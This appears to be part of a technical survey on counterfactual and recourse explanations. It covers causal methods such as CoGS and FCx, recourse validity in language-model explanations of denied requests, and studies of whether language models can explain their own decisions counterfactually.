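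They also tested the method on the German Credit data, with four features: gender, age, loan amount and repayment period. For a 32-year-old man who wanted a loan of $1,938 over 24 months, the nearest counterfactual was to wait six years. The causal method's advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 rejected applicants, ordinary counterfactuals required an average of 39% more effort than the causal advice for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree.

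These savings are real only if the causal model is right. Karimi and colleagues chose which features affect which, and estimated the size of the effects by linear regression. They used the same model to choose the advice and to predict its consequences, so the experiment could not reveal an error in the model.

### CoGS: consequences as rules

ASP can represent consequences as well as permitted changes. Dasgupta (2025), in *Generating Causally Compliant Counterfactual Explanations using ASP*, describes a tool called CoGS that does this. In one example, a bank rejects John because his credit score is below 600. He cannot change the score directly, but clearing his debt would raise it to 620. In simplified form, the rule is

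```
credit_score(620) :- debt(0).
```

CoGS searches for a sequence of steps that leads from rejection to approval, and labels each step as direct or causal. For example, John clears his debt, which is a direct step, and his credit score rises as a result, which is a causal step. John can see from the explanation what to do first and what to expect afterwards, whereas an ordinary counterfactual would list only the higher score.

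The search runs on s(CASP), a version of ASP that works backwards from a question. Most ASP solvers begin by replacing the variables in each rule with every possible value, which can produce a very large program. Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* that s(CASP) skips this step. It finds only the facts relevant to the question, and the proof it builds serves as a justification.

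*Counterfactual Explanation Generation with s(CASP)* (2023) describes how s(CASP) creates a dual rule for every rule, to prove the opposite. If the model's rules define who is rejected, a user can ask for a proof that someone is not rejected, and the possible proofs describe the counterfactuals.

s(CASP) creates the dual rules by treating "if" as "if and only if". Dasgupta takes this as the definition of a cause, where the effect occurs when the cause is present and not otherwise. This is risky when the list of causes is incomplete. If clearing all debt is the only listed way to reach a score of 620, CoGS will derive that nobody with any debt can have that score. In reality, many borrowers with debts have good credit scores, and John may only need to pay off part of what he owes.

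Dasgupta tested CoGS on three datasets, using FOLD-SE to learn both the decision rules and the causal rules. On the Adult data, one path changes a 28-year-old man's relationship from "unmarried" to "husband", and his marital status then changes from "never married" to "married". The path also raises his capital gain from $6,000 to above $6,849 but includes no action that would produce the increase. On German Credit, the learned rule requires anyone whose job is "unemployed" to also have "unemployed" as the length of their current employment. FOLD-SE found no causal rules in the third dataset, which covers used cars.

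Neither rule describes one event causing another. A man becomes married at the moment he becomes a husband, and the two employment columns record the same fact. The rules help keep a record consistent, but the rules mined by Yu and colleagues can do that without any claim about causes. The examples do not test whether CoGS can learn a relationship like the one between debt and credit scores.

Finding a path took 1.1 to 3.2 seconds with four to seven features, and Dasgupta names computing time as a limitation. CoGS also needs the model to be expressed as a set of rules, so for a neural network it would have to use a rule-based surrogate.

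### FCx: consequences as penalties

*FCx*, from September 2026, trains a neural network to generate counterfactuals. The network is a variational autoencoder, which compresses each input into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. Penalties added during training are meant to turn the rebuilt version into a counterfactual that gets a different prediction, makes few changes to the input and closely resembles other examples.

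Two kinds of penalty represent background knowledge. One kind enforces hard constraints, which come from a domain expert. On the Adult data, one version of FCx uses the rule that age cannot fall, and another uses the rule that anyone who gains education must also get older. The penalty for the first rule is $\max(0, \text{old age} - \text{new age})$, which is the number of years by which age falls, or zero if it doesn't fall.

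The soft constraints come from the data. The PC algorithm tests which features are still related once the values of others are known, and draws a graph of likely causes and effects. FCx then adds the penalty

$$\lambda_1 \sum_{\text{unlinked}} \mathrm{Cov}(p,q)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_{\text{linked}} \max\bigl(0,\; \theta - \mathrm{Cov}(p,q)\bigr)^2,$$

where the sums run over pairs of features $p$ and $q$. Covariance is positive when two features tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The penalty pushes it towards zero for pairs without a link in the graph and above a threshold $\theta$ for pairs with one.

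This penalty describes cause and effect poorly. As written, it penalises any link in which one feature lowers the other, as debt lowers a credit score. It also penalises a relationship between two features that are connected only through a third. If education affects occupation and occupation affects income, then education and income should rise together, but the graph has no direct link between them. Because covariance is the same in both directions, the penalty does not depend on which feature is the cause.

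The table shows how often counterfactuals obeyed the hard constraints. For the Law School data, the first rule concerns the entrance exam score, and the second combines that score with the tier of the law school. Folktables is a newer set of census records.

| Dataset | First rule: DiCE | First rule: FCx | Second rule: DiCE | Second rule: FCx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11.7% | 74.9% | 11.5% | 82.9% |
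| Census | 93.5% | 94.0% | 88.4% | 90.8% |
| Law School | 85.5% | 93.3% | 24.2% | 94.6% |
| Folktables | 8.0% | 91.0% | 10.0% | 84.3% |

Every FCx counterfactual changed the prediction. On the Adult data, however, a quarter of them made people younger, although the abstract contains the phrase "guaranteeing feasibility". This can happen because a penalty is only one of several goals, and a better result on another goal may outweigh it. The second rule also places no limit on the age of someone whose education falls.

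DiCE evidently ran without the age rule in this test, because its range setting could have excluded all lower ages. With that setting, it would have scored 100%, compared with 74.9% for FCx, though perhaps with fewer counterfactuals.

A neural network can follow such rules without exception. In *PAR* (Sabu, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026), the network assigns a probability to each possible value of each feature. The program sets the probability of forbidden values to zero before choosing, so no result can break a listed dependency or lower a feature that may only rise. This method requires dividing numerical features into intervals.

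The soft constraints contributed little on most datasets. Adding them raised compliance with the second rule by 2 to 3 percentage points on Adult, Census and Law School, and by 13 on Folktables. When the researchers varied a setting of the PC algorithm, the standard deviation of the scores was between 2.6 and 3.8 points, so the smaller gains may not be reliable. The score also covers only the hard rule, so the experiment does not show whether the counterfactuals respect the causal links that the algorithm inferred.

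PACE holds age fixed, so all its suggestions to gain a level of education would break FCx's second rule, which requires a person who gains education to also get older. Each of these suggestions still scores as fully plausible under PACE's own rules.

Penalties for unusual combinations can also discourage useful advice. Karimi and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method by Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, on which FCx builds. That method adds a penalty when a feature departs from the value its causes predict, as when someone saves more at the same salary. It therefore favours changes to features without causes in the model. These are often age, gender or birthplace, which are the least useful to recommend changing.

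### Where the causal rules come from

Karimi and colleagues concede that the true causal model is rarely known. Their method needs both the graph of causes and the size of each effect, and an error in either can make the advice fail. If the applicant saves only 10 cents of each extra dollar instead of 30, a salary of $85,000 brings savings to $26,000 and the score to 215,000, so the bank will reject them again. They would have needed a salary of about $91,700 to be approved.

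Data can suggest the size of an effect but may mislead. Older people often have both higher salaries and more savings, partly because they have worked longer. A regression of savings on salary that leaves out age will include some of the effect of age in the effect of salary, and overstate how much a raise would add. Even a correct average estimate may be wrong for an applicant who has to spend the whole raise on rent.

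Inferring the graph is even harder. The PC algorithm assumes that no unrecorded feature affects two of the recorded ones, and several graphs can fit the same data equally well. For example, if the data contain only education and income, and the two are related, independence tests cannot show which affects the other. CoGS has a user approve the rules that FOLD-SE learns. This approval is the only evidence that the rules are causal, because FOLD-SE learns rules that predict one feature from others, and such rules can predict a cause from its effect.

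Some consequences, such as the link between age and account length, need no estimation and can safely be hard constraints. How much of a raise someone will save depends on their behaviour, and the applicant probably knows more about that than the bank does. A tool could ask them, and use zero if they are unsure. With zero, the advice would be a salary of $100,000, which may be more than they need but will be enough as long as their savings do not fall.

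The bank can also state the whole target, a salary of $85,000 and savings of $28,000. The model approves anyone with those values, however salary and savings are related. The causal assumption then affects only how hard the target looks to reach, and an applicant who saves less than expected can see that they have not reached it yet.

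## Language model explanations of denied requests

Explanations written by language models often include only part of what a person has to change, even when the decision follows from published rules in the prompt. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes an invented application for US public housing. The family's net assets exceed the $100,000 limit, and it also owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone bars it from public housing. Given the rules and the application, Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, explained that the family's assets were too high. This is true, and the explanation cites the right regulation, but if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be denied again because of the home.

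The home may even have been the easier problem to solve. eCFR's *Restriction on assistance to families based on assets* exempts any family that is offering its property for sale from the rule about homes, so the family could have met that rule by putting the house on the market. But the explanation gave the family no reason to look for the exception.

### Recourse validity

Arunkumar V calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has it if some change to the features it cites, with the request itself held fixed, would reverse the decision. Let $C$ be the features the explanation cites as reasons, $G$ the goal features, which describe what the person is asking for, and $D$ the decision of the rule system. An explanation of a denied case $x$ is recourse-valid if

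$$\exists y:\ \bigl(y_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \notin C \setminus G\bigr)\ \text{and}\ D(y) = \text{allow}.$$

The cited features must contain a contrastive explanation that does not involve changing the goal features. The explanation about assets fails this test but would pass if it also cited the home.

Goal features are a kind of user requirement. A student who applies for a Pell grant, a US federal grant for undergraduates, wants that grant, so advice to apply for other aid doesn't count. For a borrower, the goal feature would be the loan amount. The definition can only fix that amount, not set a minimum. The invented bank's applicant asked for 12,000 euros but could manage with 10,000, and the test would exclude the smaller loan.

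A second version of the test also holds immutable features constant, a kind of feasibility constraint. Examples are citizenship and an existing bachelor's degree, the latter of which makes a person ineligible for a Pell grant.

A reason that seems adequate can become useless advice once the goal is fixed. Kubernetes runs programs in containers, which it groups into pods. Some organisations forbid privileged containers because they have broad control over the machine they run on. Open Policy Agent's ready-made rule for this, *Privileged Container*, rejects a request if it is not an update and the pod includes a privileged container that isn't on a list of exceptions. The rule skips updates because nobody can change the privileged setting of an existing pod.

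Suppose a developer tries to create a pod with two privileged containers, A and B. Leaving the exceptions aside, there are two sufficient reasons for the rejection. One is that the request is not an update and A is privileged, and the other is that the request is not an update and B is privileged. If an explanation gives only the first reason, the developer can act on it only by changing A, because they want a new pod and have nothing to update. The rule will then still reject the pod because of B. The explanation seems adequate if we ignore the developer's goal, because turning the request into an update would get around both reasons.

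### Why one true reason is often not enough

An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when the features it lets the person change include at least one from every reason for the denial. This follows from the duality between sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations. For example, suppose an archive admits visitors who owe no fines and either have a reader's card or come on a weekday with a member of staff. A visitor with no fines comes alone on a Saturday without a card. The two reasons for the denial are "no card and Saturday" and "no card and alone". Either one is enough as an explanation, because both include the missing card, and the archive would admit the visitor with a card.

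Now suppose the visitor also owes a fine, a third reason that shares no feature with the other two. "No card and Saturday" is still true, but neither a card nor a weekday visit will help until the visitor pays the fine, and paying the fine alone won't help either.

A developer can therefore tell from the rules, before running any language model, when a single reason will fail. Arunkumar V did this for seven rule systems. Two use Cedar, a language for access rules, two use Gatekeeper, which checks requests to Kubernetes, and three encode US eligibility rules. The last two columns of the table show shares of the denials that have several reasons.

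| Rule system | Goal held fixed | Denials with several reasons | No single reason is enough | No recourse with goal and immutable features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document sharing (Cedar) | the action | 1,900 of 4,504 | 95% | 15% |
| Code repository (Cedar) | the action | 16 of 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Permitted software sources (Gatekeeper) | none | 192 of 448 | 100% | 0% |
| Privileged containers (Gatekeeper) | new pod or update | 56 of 276 | 100% | 0% |
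| Food assistance (SNAP) | none | 2,176 of 3,108 | 95% | 45% |
| Student aid (Title IV) | the aid programme | 3,246 of 3,428 | 99.8% | 70% |
| Public housing (HUD) | none | 2,204 of 2,292 | 100% | 86% |

The code repository is the exception because all its reasons involve the user's role, much as the archive's first two reasons involve the card.

These counts weight every combination of feature values equally, so they are a poor guide to real applicants. In the housing system, 2,292 of the 2,304 combinations lead to a denial. Rare disqualifications, such as lifetime registration as a sex offender, appear far more often in these combinations than among actual families. Real denials with several reasons are probably less common than the table suggests, but when they occur, an explanation that gives only one reason will fail in the same way.

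### How often models give recourse

For each system, Arunkumar V drew 30 denials with several reasons and 30 with one, for a total of 420 cases. Twenty models wrote explanations: 11 open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters, four with 27 to 32 billion, and five frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The last two groups explained only the denials with several reasons. Each model received the request, the decision and the rules, and wrote five explanations per case for an audit log, each two to four sentences long. Including those from other versions of the prompt, the models produced 141,750 explanations.

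Another language model then listed the features that each explanation cited as reasons, and a program checked whether any change to those features would reverse the decision. Arunkumar V also labelled 200 explanations by hand, and 95% of these labels matched the automatic ones. Most of the mismatches were explanations that passed the automatic check but failed the manual one.

When a denial had several reasons, the small open models gave recourse in 23–70% of cases, the larger open models in 44–97%, and the frontier models in 92–99%. Turning on reasoning before answering (or, for one model, turning it up) raised the rates of four open models from 40–77% to 89–99%.

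All groups did worse as the number of independent reasons grew:

| Reasons for the denial | Small open models | Small open models asked for every rule | Open models with reasoning | Frontier models | Features in the smallest working change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% | 4.5 |

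The last row covers only 34 cases. Arunkumar V reran three frontier models, each of which had scored 76%, on these cases with more reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score rose to 93% and GPT-6 Luna's to 88%, but Claude Haiku 4.5's rose only to 78%.

All 11 small models also chose less helpful facts than a random selection of the same number from the facts that belonged to some reason. The models tended to include all the facts from one reason, while a random selection spreads across the reasons. For someone who needs recourse, one fact from each of three reasons is more useful than three facts from the same reason.

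### Checking the outcome instead of the facts

A company that deploys such a model might check whether the model's explanations are correct. Arunkumar V measured how well different checks separate recourse-valid explanations from the rest, using AUROC, the probability that a check rates a randomly chosen recourse-valid explanation above a randomly chosen one that is not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

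One check tests whether an explanation gives a reason that the rule system itself reports. It scored 0.93 for small models on denials with one reason, and 0.49 across all models on denials with several reasons. Among explanations of denials with several reasons, 17,859 gave at least one complete and true reason, but 37% of these would have left the person with another denial.

Language models acting as judges had the same difficulty when asked whether the reasons were true. They rated 84–89% of explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings scored between 0.56 and 0.62. The same judges then rated whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts cited. On this question, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, Gemma-4-31B 0.92 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67. This question is useful only if the judge can apply the rules reliably, and a developer needs the exact check to find out which judges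 can. A developer who already has the rules as a program might as well use the exact check throughout, although it still needs a model to identify the cited features.

In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in how models justify their rule-based decisions. On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions had incomplete justifications, and the best of 17 automatic evaluators detected these with an AUROC of only 0.58. In one example, a model correctly rejects a claim but cites a missed deadline as the reason, although the claimant had a valid waiver and the actual problem was a lack of coverage. Completeness is a different standard from recourse validity. Among the recourse-valid explanations in Arunkumar V's study, 23% were incomplete, because an explanation needs only one feature from each reason to be recourse-valid.

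### Asking for every rule

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt asking for every rule or missing permission behind the denial. This raised scores by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had scored below 90%. The frontier models gained at most 5 points because they had little room to improve. The small models cited 4.6 facts per explanation on average, up from 3.3, and most of them also cited more irrelevant facts.

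Arunkumar V found that asking three small models to tell the person exactly what would need to change made almost no difference. When the prompt included all the reasons for the denial, computed from the rules, the same models gave recourse in 95% of cases on average. An agency that runs its rules as a program can add these reasons to the prompt without needing a better language model.

Listing every reason for a rejection can conflict with guidance from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, which tells lenders that disclosing more than four is "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". But if five reasons each justify a rejection, an applicant who fixes only the four named in a notice will still be rejected. Arunkumar V suggests that explanations of eligibility decisions should either name every reason or mention that more than one applies. The second option keeps the notice short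 and at least warns the applicant that fixing the named problem may not be enough.

### Carrying out the advice as written

An explanation has recourse validity if some change to the features it cites would reverse the denial, even if the explanation never suggests that change. An explanation that cites every changeable feature therefore always passes if recourse exists, though it gives little guidance.

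Arunkumar V extracted the specific changes proposed in explanations and ran the rules on the altered requests. When asked what would need to change, three small models proposed a usable change in 81–86% of explanations. Making exactly those changes led to approval for only 17–21% of explanations, although 25–34% were recourse-valid. Even among recourse-valid explanations, the changes led to approval only 59–64% of the time.

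In another test, 13 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, explained the denial to the person who made the request. Depending on the model, between 37% and 95% of the explanations were recourse-valid, but only 8% to 56% contained advice that worked as written. The models were asked to explain why the request had failed but not to give advice, so some of the gap comes from explanations that never proposed a specific change. No people took part in these tests. A real applicant might work out the right change from an explanation that only named the problem, or might misunderstand good advice.

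### Limits of the benchmark

The exact check requires explicit rules and few possible inputs. The largest system has 5,376 input combinations, so a program can try them all. A bank's neural network may have too many combinations to try and no written rules for a language model to consult. One result suggests how much harder the task would be without written rules. Gemma-4-31B gave recourse in 97% of cases with the rules in its prompt and in 58% without them. On the housing cases, the rate fell from 100% to 15%.

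The test also treats features as independent, so a family can give up its home without any effect on its other assets. But selling a home brings in cash, which could keep the family above the asset limit. Adding such links would require domain constraints or causal rules like those the other tools use.

People need to know when no change they could make would reverse a denial, but Arunkumar V did not measure whether the language models' explanations included this. In 23 of the 30 housing cases with several reasons, immutable features alone forced the denial. Methods that prove no recourse exists can identify the people in such cases.

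### Language models explaining their own decisions

A language model can also make the decision itself, often without written rules. It can then try to explain the decision with a counterfactual example, and anyone can test the explanation by running the model on that example.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, had seven open models answer questions, rewrite each question so that the model's own answer would change to a given target, and then answer the new version. On school maths problems, six of the seven models hit the target less than 10% of the time. In one case, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had to rewrite a problem so that its answer would be 25. The correct answer to the new problem was 22, and the model answered 26. Such failures partly reflect weak arithmetic, and the models did much better at changing the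 sentiment of a film review.

The results also depended on whether the earlier conversation was still in the prompt. On the maths problems, one model's success rate rose from 0% to 86% when the prompt included its original answer and the instruction to change it. A new applicant's case would not include that conversation, so a fresh prompt is the fairer test.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) also measured how close the counterfactuals were to the original inputs. They used three small datasets about income, house prices and heart disease, and ran each model on every possible combination of two to four features to find the nearest input that would change each decision. On the income data, the seven models' counterfactuals changed the decision 97% of the time on average, but many altered the input far more than necessary. When OpenAI's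 o3 had to describe a house that it would price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset, with the most rooms and floors, in 46% of cases.

When the models were asked for the smallest change to the input that would alter their answer, they usually changed too little. The success rate on the income data fell from 97% to 36%, and no model found the nearest counterfactual in more than 32% of cases on any dataset. Mayne and colleagues read 30 reasoning traces from one model and found no attempt to predict its own answer to the altered input. Telling the model to do so raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

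Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, and newer evidence is more encouraging. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) compared ten models on two text tasks and found that each doubling in size went with a 12-point increase in the share of counterfactuals that changed the model's answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models on the measured effects of thousands of prompt edits. The models became better at predicting whether a new edit would change their own behaviour, including on kinds of prompts not in the training data.

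Explanations in ordinary prose can also be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave five language models the explanations that 18 other models had written for their decisions, and asked the five to predict each model's decisions on similar cases. The explanations reduced prediction errors by 11–37%, but 5–15% of the explanations misled all five predictors.

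Asking a model for its most important factors is less reliable. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) had eight models recommend financial advisers and name the three client features that influenced them most. In about 58% of responses, a feature the model had not named had more measured influence than the least influential of the three. One of the paper's two measures changes a single feature at a time, which can understate the influence of features that are each enough to produce the decision. In the housing case, neither the assets nor the home would matter by that measure, because changing either one alone leaves the denial in place.

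A developer can test a counterfactual suggestion before the applicant sees it by running the model again on the suggested input in a fresh prompt. This shows whether the change would reverse the denial, without relying on the model's ability to predict its own decisions. The program that runs this test can also check the applicant's own requirements, such as a minimum loan amount, and prompt the model for another suggestion if either check fails.
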